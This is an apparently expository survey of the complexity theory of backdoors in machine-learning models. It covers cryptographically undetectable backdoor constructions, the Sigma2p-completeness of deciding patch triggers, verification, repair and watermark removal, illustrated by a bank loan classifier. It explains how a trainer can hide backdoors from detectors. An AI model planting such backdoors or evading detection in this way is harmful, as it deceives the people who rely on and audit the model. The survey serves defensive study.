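# The computational complexity of detecting and removing backdoors in machine-learning models

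## What a backdoor is and what it means for a problem to be hard

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted property that lets anyone who holds a secret change the model's output on chosen inputs. Backdoors are a concern mainly when one party trains a model and another relies on it. Training takes data, computing power and expertise, so many organisations buy models from specialists. They receive a long list of numbers without having seen how it was produced. Whether a buyer can find or remove a backdoor depends on how much computation the task requires. Computational complexity theory studies such requirements, which in this case vary sharply with the exact definition of the task.

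*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and approves or refuses the loan. Before using it, the bank tests it on applications the company has not seen, and it does well. But the company has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the least significant digits of the loan amount, guarantees approval. The company can then charge customers on the side to tell them which digits to change. The bank's test had almost no chance of exposing this, because an application with the right digits hardly ever turns up by accident.

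A trigger is an input that activates the backdoor, or the change that turns an ordinary input into such an input. The backdoor key is the secret needed to produce triggers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a tax authority instead of a bank. The trigger might be a particular way of writing an address, such as "E" for "East". Or the model could contain a secret list of people whose filings always pass, in which case those filings would need no change.

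Even a classifier that nobody has tampered with can have a weakness that resembles a backdoor, in which a slight, well-chosen change to an input flips the output. Inputs changed in this way are called adversarial examples. Unlike adversarial examples, which anyone may find and exploit, a backdoor can be used only by someone who holds its key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor even where honest training would have produced a classifier with no adversarial examples.

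### Five tasks for a defender

People speak loosely of "detecting" a backdoor, and the word covers tasks of very different difficulty.

Judging a model means deciding, from the model alone, whether it contains a backdoor. The bank must do this on the day of delivery, before any customer has applied. Finding a trigger means producing an application on which the planted behaviour appears. Reconstructing the rule means recovering the function that separates triggers from all other inputs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers reconstruction the most important task against an attacker who can make a new trigger whenever the defender blocks one, but notes that results about reconstruction do not settle the other tasks.

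In run-time detection, the bank has received a particular application and wants to know whether it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* because others had shown that judging a whole model can be infeasible. The last task, mitigation, means obtaining correct outputs without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare it to washing one's hands (an analogy they credit to Or Zamir), since soap removes germs that nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none.

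One construction shows that most of these tasks can differ in difficulty. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign any message, while everyone else can check signatures but cannot forge them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues add a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. Whenever one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker determines the output. An engineer who reads the model's full description may well notice the checker, which makes it easy to judge the model. She can also use the checker to test whether an incoming application is a trigger. Yet she cannot produce a trigger, because that would require forging a signature. If she can only query the model, she cannot judge it either, because it behaves like the ordinary classifier until someone submits a valid signature.

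Conversely, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoored models that even a detector with unlimited computing power cannot reliably distinguish from honestly trained ones, although such a detector could find triggers by trying every possibility. A theorem that backdoors are undetectable must therefore specify the task, the detector's computing power and what the detector may examine.

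### The formal definition

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues build their definition from three efficient algorithms, which may make random choices and must run in time polynomial in a size parameter n. One can think of n as the scale of the learning problem. It is also the security parameter, so a larger n should make the attacker's secret safer.

- **Train** is the honest procedure. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h₀, whose output on any input is +1 or −1.
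- **Backdoor** draws examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier h₁ together with a backdoor key bk.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key bk, and returns a new input x′.

The new input must be within a fixed distance γ of the old one, and it must flip the output, so that h₁(x′) = −h₁(x). The flip must work for every x in a specified set, which in the strongest constructions contains all inputs. For models that output a number between −1 and 1, the attacker chooses a target of −1 or 1, and the output on x′ must be within a tolerance β of it. The key may contain a complete copy of h₁, so the attacker can still have the model after handing it over.

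Undetectability is a further condition, which requires that for every data distribution D, no efficient detector can distinguish the models that Backdoor returns (without their keys) from the models that Train returns. It has two main forms. In black-box undetectability, the detector can submit as many inputs as its running time permits and observe the outputs. In white-box undetectability, it receives the full description of the model, which for a neural network means every weight and connection. The white-box guarantee is stronger because a detector with the full description can run the model on any input itself. Both terms describe the detector's access here, but much of the literature on attacks uses them for the attacker's access, which often causes confusion.

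An undetectable backdoor therefore cannot noticeably reduce the model's accuracy. If h₁ made noticeably more mistakes than h₀ on data from D, we could efficiently tell them apart by counting mistakes on a fresh sample. Triggers must also be vanishingly rare in D, so the bank's accuracy test would come out well even with the backdoor in place.

The definition compares Backdoor with Train. Some such comparison is necessary because either procedure might produce the same list of weights, so the weights alone don't show which one was used. A model "looks" backdoored if an honest trainer would have been much less likely to produce it, and this can't be judged without specifying the distribution of honest models, called the reference distribution.

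If the bank fixes the training data and requires a procedure that makes no random choices, honest training yields exactly one model, and a bank able to repeat the training would catch any departure from it. Real training procedures do make random choices, typically in setting the initial weights, which an attacker can manipulate. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

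A reference distribution can also make the attacker's task too easy. Bogdanov and colleagues raise this objection to a later line of work that extends white-box backdoors to larger networks and language models, because it requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. It is a theorem that a backdoor can be hidden among such circuits, but this has little relevance for a buyer whose honest supplier would never have included them.

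### Detectors with and without limits on computing power

Let P be the distribution of honest models and Q the distribution of backdoored ones. A detector receives one model, drawn from P or Q, and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". Its advantage is the probability that it outputs 1 on a model from Q minus the probability that it outputs 1 on a model from P. A detector that always outputs 1, or that outputs a random bit regardless of the model, has advantage zero.

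With no limit on computing power, a detector amounts to a set S of models on which it outputs 1. The best possible S contains exactly those models that are more likely under Q than under P. The advantage of this best detector is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)| = ½ · Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|,

where the sum runs over all models z. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no model in common. If a fair coin decides whether the model comes from P or Q, the best detector guesses correctly with probability ½ + ½·TV(P, Q), so at a distance of 0.02 it is right 51 per cent of the time. A backdoor is statistically undetectable when this distance is small. More samples would help the detector, though only so much: with k independent models from the same source its advantage is at most k times as large. A buyer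 usually has one.

Computational indistinguishability relaxes the demand by considering only efficient detectors. Two families of distributions, with one pair for each n, are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient detector has negligible advantage, meaning an advantage that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and the inverse of every other polynomial in n. The threshold is this strict because an efficient detector can repeat its test, which would increase a merely small advantage. A negligible advantage stays negligible after any polynomial number of repetitions.

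The two notions can differ almost as much as possible. For example, a generator (a fixed public procedure) might stretch 128 random bits, called the seed, into a 256-bit string. There are 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the outputs make up at most a 2⁻¹²⁸ fraction of the 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length. A detector with unlimited computing power can tell generated strings from truly random ones by listing the output of every seed and checking whether a given string is on the list. It is right about every generated string and wrong about a random string with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is practically 1.

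An efficient detector cannot make that list, because running through all the seeds would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion seeds a second. Having that many seeds does not by itself make the generator secure. A generator that wrote its seed down twice would have just as many, but a detector could recognize its output by comparing the two halves. For a well-designed generator, cryptographers expect that no shortcut exists and that every efficient detector does hardly better than chance. (Strictly, "efficient" has no meaning at one fixed length, so the formal statement concerns a family of generators that stretch n bits to 2n.) Nobody has proved this for any generator, so it remains an assumption, and most undetectable backdoors rest on assumptions of the same kind.

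Suppose a trainer who should use 256 truly random bits uses the generator's output instead and changes nothing else. If an efficient detector could tell the resulting models from honest ones, anyone could use it to test whether a string came from the generator. They would run the training procedure with the string as its source of random choices, give the model to the detector, and use the detector's answer. Because training is also efficient, this test would be efficient and would break the generator. So if the generator is secure, no such detector exists. This substitution alone gives the trainer no control over the model. Control requires a source of false randomness that contains a usable secret, but the same argument explains why the substitution goes unnoticed.

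### P, NP and the level above

An argument of this kind, called a reduction, turns any method for solving one problem into a method for solving another. Reductions are the main tool of complexity theory, which uses them to compare problems whose absolute difficulty nobody can establish.

The basic dividing line between easy and hard problems is polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ exceeds 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head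 that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying them all.

In co-NP, by contrast, every "no" answer has a short certificate. Questions about neural networks can fall into either class. Whether the bank's classifier approves at least one application with a declared income below some figure is an NP question, because any such approved application is a certificate for "yes". Whether the classifier refuses all applications below that figure is a co-NP question, because a single approved one proves that the answer is "no".

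A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of many clauses, each listing three alternatives ("a, or not b, or c"). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Tens of thousands of other problems are also NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would put all of NP in P. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, but that October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some fixed c greater than zero. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n·log log n/√(log n). This is slower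 than any fixed multiple of n, but the running time is still far above any polynomial.

Some questions about backdoors seem to fall outside both NP and co-NP. One example is whether the last digits of the amount can be set so that every application carrying those digits gets approved. A "yes" answer has a natural certificate, the digits, but checking it means confirming that all applications with those digits are approved, which is itself a co-NP question. Problems of the form "there exists a y such that for all z a quickly checkable condition holds" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and co-NP are on the first level, and each further alternation between "exists" and "for all" adds a level. Most researchers believe that the levels are all distinct, which would make the hardest problems on the second level strictly harder than anything on the first.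 Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether a network contains a fixed-pattern trigger of this kind is complete for Σ₂ᵖ.

### Hard in the worst case and hard on average

Results about P, NP and Σ₂ᵖ concern the worst case. If a problem lies outside P, every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, but those instances may be rare, so the result may matter little in practice. For example, anyone can find a factor of a randomly chosen whole number half the time, because half of all whole numbers are even. Factoring is hard in special cases, such as products of two large primes.

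An attacker needs average-case hardness, not just worst-case hardness. The classifier the company delivers must defeat the bank's detector with overwhelming probability; it isn't enough that some loan classifier would. Average-case hardness always refers to a particular way of generating instances, just as undetectability refers to Train and Backdoor. Wurm compares the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness theorem with the cryptographic constructions of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues and concludes that neither result implies the other. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem may have many easy instances, and planting a backdoor that no efficient detector can find does not show how hard the hardest instances of the general problem are.

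The simplest form of average-case hardness that cryptography can use is a one-way function, a function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. If someone picks x at random and reveals f(x), every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to f(x). Multiplying two large random primes is an old candidate. A secure generator of the kind described above is another, since an algorithm that recovered seeds from outputs could also distinguish outputs from random strings.

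If P equalled NP, there would be no one-way functions, because a preimage of f(x) is a short certificate that can be checked quickly, so an efficient method for NP problems would find one. This is why Fortnow remarks, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that artificial intelligence is delivering the benefits of P = NP without the loss of cryptography. Nobody knows whether the converse holds. P might differ from NP while every function that is easy to compute is also easy to invert on most inputs. NP-complete problems would then still be hard in the worst case, but that hardness would not help an attacker hide a backdoor.

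If one-way functions exist, digital signatures and pseudorandom functions exist too. Digital signatures make the black-box backdoor in the signature example possible. Pseudorandom functions are functions with a secret key whose outputs no efficient observer can distinguish from those of a function chosen completely at random.

Pseudorandom functions also limit what a computer can learn from examples. The standard model of such learning is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives random inputs x from an unknown distribution, each with its label f(x), where f belongs to a known class of functions. Given an error bound ε and a failure probability δ, it must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis that disagrees with f on at most an ε fraction of inputs. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if one algorithm does this for every f in the class and every distribution,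 in time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and 1/δ. Reconstructing the rule behind a set of triggers is a learning problem of this type, and Christiano and colleagues show that efficient learnability is also enough for run-time detection.

Here too, the data can determine more than an efficient algorithm can extract from them. Consider a class of 2¹²⁸ functions, one for each 128-bit key. A function that differs from the true one on more than 1 per cent of inputs agrees with m random examples with probability at most 0.99ᵐ. Summing this bound over all the keys shows that about 9,400 examples are enough to ensure, with 99 per cent confidence, that every function consistent with them differs from the true one on at most 1 per cent of inputs. A learner with unlimited computation can find such a function by trying every key. If the functions are pseudorandom, an efficient learner with the same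 examples can predict the next label hardly better than a coin toss.

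## Deciding whether a network contains a trigger in the worst case

The bank's question about the last digits of the loan amount is one case of a general decision problem that Wurm defines. It concerns triggers that overwrite a fixed part of the input with fixed values, whatever the rest of the input contains. An instance consists of

- a neural network N, which gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one (the lower-numbered class in a tie),
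- a patch I, meaning the list of input coordinates that the trigger overwrites,
- a finite alphabet G of numbers that may appear in those coordinates,
- a set A of admissible inputs, described by linear inequalities, and
- a target class j.

The question is whether

∃ τ ∈ Gᴵ ∀ x ∈ A: N puts x[I ↦ τ] in class j,

where x[I ↦ τ] is the input x with the values τ written over its coordinates in I. For the bank, I is the last few digits of the amount, G is the digits 0 to 9, A is everything a customer might submit, and j is approval.

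The Σ₂ᵖ-completeness theorem applies to ReLU networks, a very common type. Each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar, earlier claim that detecting backdoors is NP-hard, but its result is about deciding whether a network agrees with a second, given function on every input. A bank that already had a trusted model to use for this comparison would have little need for the suspicious one.

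### Checking a single patch

Once someone proposes particular digits, the bank still has to check that N approves every application carrying them, which is a co-NP problem. Researchers in neural-network verification study the complementary problem, called reachability, of deciding whether some input in one region produces an output in another. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a solver for reachability, tried it on networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, and stated that the problem is NP-complete.

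The statement was right, but its proof had gaps in both directions, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) closed. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. But an input is a list of real numbers, and their argument did not limit how many digits those numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU nodes are active, meaning which of them receive a sum of at least zero. Once these are fixed, every node computes a linear function, so finding an input becomes a linear program. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, and any that has a solution has one with polynomially many digits. A network with k ReLU nodes has at most 2ᵏ activation patterns, so reachability can be decided in polynomial time when k is bounded.

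The hardness proof translates 3-SAT formulas into networks and needs a component that rejects inputs between 0 ("false") and 1 ("true"). The original component accepted every number between 0 and 1, so a network could have a solution when its formula had none. The replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Checking remains hard for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (a negative number, zero and a positive number). *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that it is co-NP-hard even to decide whether the single output of a one-hidden-layer network stays below a threshold.

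The trigger problem puts "there exists a patch" in front of such a question. Since a patch is a short list of symbols from G, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. Wurm proves this kind of membership using a 1985 theorem of Eduardo Sontag about formulas that add and compare real numbers but never multiply two unknowns. Deciding such a formula with k alternating blocks of "exists" and "for all" is complete for the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. A ReLU network with known weights can be written as a formula of this type whose length is proportional to the network's size.

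### A network that counts satisfied clauses

To prove hardness, Wurm starts from a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values to the variables u makes a formula ψ(u, v) true for every assignment to the other variables v. The formula ψ consists of terms joined by "or", and each term is three literals joined by "and". A literal is a variable or its negation.

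Negating ψ gives a 3-SAT formula φ, whose m clauses must all hold. The original statement is true exactly when, for some choice of u, every v violates at least one clause of φ. The reduction builds a network M that counts the satisfied clauses of φ. M has one real-valued input z for each variable and works in three steps.

1. The literal "a" gets the value 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1). This is 0 up to z = ½, rises to 1 at z = 1 and then stays there. The literal "not a" gets the mirror image, 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z), which is 1 for z ≤ 0 and falls to 0 at z = ½.
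2. For each clause, the network adds its three literal values to get s and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which caps the sum at 1.
3. The output M is the sum of the clause values.

If all inputs are 0 or 1, M is the number of satisfied clauses. Rounding any other real input, with values above ½ going to 1 and the rest to 0, never lowers M. A literal that is false after rounding had value 0 before rounding, so a clause that is unsatisfied after rounding contributed 0 before, and every other clause contributed at most 1. Therefore, once u is fixed to zeros and ones, the maximum of M is m if some v satisfies φ, and at most m − 1 otherwise.

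The threshold m − ½ separates these cases, so class 1 gets the score M and class 2 gets the constant score m − ½. The patch covers the u inputs, the alphabet is {0, 1}, every real input is admissible, and class 2 is the target. A patch is then a trigger exactly when M is below m − ½ for every v, or equivalently when its u makes the original statement true. The network's size is proportional to the formula's, so an efficient algorithm for the trigger problem would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

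Take the statement "there exists u such that for all v: (u and v) or (u and not v)". Its negation has two clauses, "not u or not v" and "not u or v", so the threshold is 1.5. (Repeating "not u" supplies the third literal of each clause.)

| u | v | not u or not v | not u or v | M | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

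When u = 1, the count is 1 for either value of v, so u = 1 is a trigger. It still works at intermediate values of v. At v = 0.6, for instance, "v" has the value 0.2 and "not v" has the value 0, so M is only 0.2. When u = 0, the count is 2, and the network chooses class 1.

### Why robustness checks are not enough

Many verification tools certify local robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given one. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether any nearby input gets a different answer is NP-complete, so certifying that none does is co-NP-complete. A bank with a perfect robustness verifier might hope to use it to find triggers too.

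An algorithm could look for a trigger by testing every patch in turn. If the patch is the last two digits of the amount on an application, this takes a hundred checks, each of whether the network approves every application with those digits. But a patch of three by three pixels with 256 grey levels can be filled in 256⁹ ways, about 5 × 10²¹. The number of fillings grows exponentially with the number of overwritten coordinates, and the hardness proof depends on patches that grow with the network. If the number of coordinates is fixed, there are only polynomially many fillings. A list giving, for each filling, an input on which it fails is then a certificate that no trigger exists, so the problem drops to co-NP.

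Suppose an efficient algorithm could decide the trigger problem for growing patches by asking a robustness verifier polynomially many questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers. The problem would then be in Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle that answers any NP question in one step. (An oracle for co-NP questions is equivalent, because swapping "yes" and "no" turns one into the other.) Because the trigger problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, all of Σ₂ᵖ would be in Pᴺᴾ. That class is closed under swapping "yes" and "no", so it would also contain the "for all, there exists" problems, and every higher level of the hierarchy would collapse into it. Most researchers believe that no such collapse occurs.

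Wurm notes that existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse already follow the expected pattern of searching over candidate triggers and testing each one. The theorem helps explain why nobody has replaced this search with a modest number of verification calls, but it does not rule out a heuristic search that usually works.

### Real-valued triggers and finite precision

The alphabet G matters because, if the trigger could contain any real numbers, the attacker could set an input of the counting network to ½. Both "a" and "not a" would then have the value 0, which is impossible when a is true or false.

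Wurm's counterexample is the single clause "u or not u or u". Both truth values satisfy it, so M = 1, above the threshold of ½, and neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger. But at u = ½, M = 0 and the network outputs the target class. The original statement is false, yet the network has a real-valued trigger, so the reduction fails. It also fails on less trivial formulas. "There exists u such that for all v, u equals v" is false, and its negation has the clauses "u or v" and "not u or not v". At u = ½, only the v literals contribute to M, and at most one of them is above zero, so M is at most 1, below the threshold of 1.5.

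The real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ by Sontag's theorem, but whether it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard is open. It may be equally hard, but showing this would require a different proof.

The gaps between the permitted values matter, not their number. With 256 grey levels, a pixel at level 127 out of 255 gives one literal the value 0.004 and the other 0, so neither is clearly true. A steeper ramp for the u variables, rising from 0 at level 127 to 1 at level 128, makes every grey level clearly true or clearly false. With this change, the reduction works for any fixed set of at least two permitted values.

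Scanners that reconstruct triggers by following gradients treat pixels as continuous, so they solve the relaxed problem. Wurm suggests that this is one reason they sometimes report "triggers" that nobody planted. The counterexample shows that this error can occur, but nobody has measured how often it does in trained networks.

Computers store every number with finitely many bits. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) find that this finite precision does not change the complexity of checking a network against the usual linear specifications. Reachability stays NP-complete both when the network's weights are already in a fixed-width format and when the instance contains exact weights together with a format to which they must be rounded.

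A higher complexity class, PSPACE (the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), also appears in this literature. Alsmann and colleagues trace it to two conditions that must hold together, not to rounding, which readers have sometimes blamed. The specification can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs, and the instance gives the bit width as an ordinary number. A width of one million takes only seven digits to write, so the numbers in the computation can be exponentially longer than the instance. Under these conditions, reachability is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic. For general floating-point arithmetic, it is PSPACE-hard, and its exact class is unknown.

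Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step. Alsmann and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard showing that this mismatch can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Their own results imply that modeling the rounding faithfully would leave the verification problem in the same complexity class.

### How well the definition captures backdoors

A classifier that approves everybody is a "yes" instance of the trigger problem, because any digits work as a trigger. The definition does not require normal behaviour on clean inputs or involve a secret key or a reference distribution, so a "yes" answer does not prove that someone tampered with the network.

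We can easily fix part of this by also requiring that some admissible input fall outside the target class. The problem stays in Σ₂ᵖ because the certificate can include such an input. It also stays hard, which we can show by adding a new variable w to the patch and "or not w" to every clause. With w = 0, every clause holds and the network always chooses class 1. With w = 1, the network behaves as before. In the worked example, u already serves this purpose. Requiring high accuracy on realistic data is a different problem because it concerns proportions of inputs, and Wurm leaves such counting versions open.

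The definition also misses some backdoors because it requires one patch that works for every input. In the signature construction of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, each backdoored input needs its own signature. That backdoor fits a definition with the quantifiers reversed, "for every input there exists a small change that alters the class". Wurm calls this property universal vulnerability and shows that deciding it is in Π₂ᵖ, the "for all, there exists" counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ, but does not prove hardness. An honest classifier is also universally vulnerable if it has an adversarial example near every input.

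Finally, a patch that works on 99 per cent of applications does not count as a trigger here, though it would be very valuable to the company. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) allows for imperfect triggers. It defines a trigger's success rate as the share of images in a chosen test set that receive the target label when the patch is stamped on each in the same position. Its method tries to establish that no patch of a given size reaches a success rate of θ.

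The method repeatedly draws K random test images and tries to prove that no patch works on all K at once. A patch with a success rate of at least 0.9 would work on all of five random images with probability at least 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. So if the proof succeeds for clearly more than 41 per cent of such draws, a statistical test can rule out any such patch at a chosen error level. In one small network, 95 draws were enough for one target label. Patches that fool a single image are easy to find even in networks without a backdoor, so the test is inconclusive when K is small. A large K makes each proof slow and increases the number of draws required.

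For each draw, the method calculates bounds on every node's value that hold for all possible patches, then looks for a patch consistent with the bounds for all K images. The bounds are loose, so it sometimes returns "unknown". Pham and Sun tried it with three-by-three-pixel patches on 51 networks that classify handwritten digits, all trained on clean data. For 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target label, they proved that no single patch worked on all of the first 100 test images. They ran the full statistical test on six small networks. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, three passed for all ten labels and a fourth passed for nine, but many other runs reached their time limits of two or ten hours.

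In one clean network, the method also found patches for two labels that succeeded on at least 80 per cent of the test images. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a network on most inputs although nobody planted them. Unlike the spurious triggers that relaxation might produce, these patches work on the test images, so a "yes" answer does not establish that a network has been tampered with.

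The trigger problem matches the one that Pham and Sun address less closely than Wurm suggests. Wurm describes the two as essentially the same and the Σ₂ᵖ theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty. With a finite test set, however, "for all inputs" becomes a finite list, so a patch with the required success rate is a certificate that can be checked quickly. The question is then in NP, one level below Σ₂ᵖ. It is still NP-hard, because with a single test image and a large patch it is an ordinary reachability problem. In exchange for the lower complexity, the guarantee covers only images like those in the test set.

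### Removal as a decision problem

Wurm also formalises two versions of removal, one of which concerns watermarks. A model's owner may deliberately plant a backdoor, in the form of key inputs with prescribed outputs, to recognise stolen copies. Given a network N, a region A of ordinary inputs, a list of keys outside A and a size limit s, the problem is to decide whether some network with at most s nodes agrees with N everywhere on A but differs from it on at least one key. If the new network's weights have polynomially many digits, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, because one can guess the new network and then check in co-NP that it agrees with N on A. Wurm conjectures that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

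The problem is hard only because of the size limit. Each key lies outside A, so it violates one of the inequalities that define A, say a·x ≤ b. A node that computes ReLU(a·x − b) is zero throughout A and positive at the key. Feeding it into the output with a large weight changes the network's answer to the key without changing its output anywhere on A. The answer is therefore "yes" whenever s leaves room for one extra node per hidden layer. A thief who doesn't know the keys cannot use this construction. It doesn't help the bank either, because applications with the trigger digits look ordinary and lie inside A, where the new network must copy the old one, including its backdoor.

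The other version, repair, is closer to what the bank wants. The problem is to decide whether changing at most k weights can bring the outputs for all inputs in A into a safe region B. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, and Wurm conjectures that it is complete for that class. The counting network is enough to prove the conjecture. One extra input is fixed at 1, and the variables u become the weights on its outgoing connections, each restricted to 0 or 1. If k equals the number of these weights, deciding whether some choice of them keeps M at or below m − ½ for all v is the same problem as before.

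Marro and Lombardi had already proved a closely related result, that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether some permitted choice of weights makes a ReLU classifier robust around a single input. Attacking the classifier is only NP-complete, and they see this difference as a reason why new defences against adversarial examples keep failing. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem concerns the worst case, and the defences failed on ordinary trained networks.

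If the weights may be any real numbers, repair is not known to be in the polynomial hierarchy. When the weights are known, each node multiplies its inputs by constants, so the constraints are linear once the activation pattern is fixed. Repair treats the weights as unknowns too, so a node may multiply an unknown weight by an unknown value from the previous layer. Over several layers this produces products of many unknowns, and Sontag's theorem no longer applies.

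Such questions fit naturally within the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class ∃ℝ consists of the problems that reduce to it. This class contains NP and is probably larger, because solutions may lack short descriptions. For example, x² = 2 has no rational solution, and a chain of n equations that starts from 2 and squares the previous unknown each time produces a number with about 2ⁿ binary digits.

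Wurm proves that the products alone can cause this hardness. The proof concerns the problem of deciding whether weights within given tolerances and some admissible input can together drive the output into a given region, as hardware faults might. This problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without ReLU, in which every node outputs its weighted sum. If the weights of such a network are fixed, the problem is a linear program. In the reduction, an input fixed at 1 turns each weight into a node value, which represents one unknown of a polynomial system. To express the constraint ab = 1, the network uses a further weight q on two connections, so that one node has the value q and another the value q·a. Requiring the first to equal b and the second to equal 1 gives the constraint. The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the tolerances shrink as any fixed inverse power of the number of weights.

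Training is also a search over weights, and *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) places it in the same class. Repair with continuous weights also requires a condition to hold for all inputs, which places it one level higher, in the class ∃∀ℝ. It is conjectured to be complete for that class. Repair tools often search over continuous weights and then round the result, which changes the problem from repair with continuous weights to repair with discrete ones.

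### Networks that people actually train

The hardness proof for the trigger problem supplies only networks that encode formulas, and these may depend on exact relations among their weights that slight noise would destroy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this possibility for the simpler task of proving that a network's output never exceeds a threshold. An adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and then every weight and constant receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. If an exact verifier ran in expected polynomial time on all such noisy networks, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomised algorithm.

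The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their m clauses fail under every assignment. The network's highest output then lies at least m/60 above or below the threshold. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but with a smaller constant, so the correct answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). In Wurm's reduction, the count lies only ½ away from the threshold however many clauses there are, so noise of a fixed size would outweigh that gap in a large network. The proof above leaves open whether the trigger problem itself remains Σ₂ᵖ-hard under noise.

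Even with the noise, the starting network is a worst case, and Soltanalian says that the theorem does not predict how long verifiers take on trained networks. Training on loan data might never produce a network that encodes a difficult formula. It might also produce one with wide margins or few undecided ReLU nodes, either of which could make checking easy.

To use this hardness, an attacker must also produce a network and a trigger that it knows, which here means choosing a formula together with a suitable u. Formulas generated along with their solutions may well be easier to solve than the hardest ones, which is why planted backdoors that are hard to detect on average rely on cryptography instead.

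## Hiding a backdoor from a detector that can only query the model

If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor without relying on unproved assumptions. Suppose the delivered classifier differs from an honest one on a single input s, which the company drew at random from 2ⁿ possibilities. Until the bank's detector queries s, it receives the same answers the honest classifier would give. So if its random choices are fixed, it makes the same queries up to that point as it would with the honest classifier. Those queries do not depend on s, so the probability that m of them include s is at most m/2ⁿ. The bank has to try half of all inputs for an even chance of finding s.

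Adapting each query to earlier answers does not help, because a failed query rules out only one input. Unlimited computing power does not help either. With n = 128, a trillion queries succeed with probability about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

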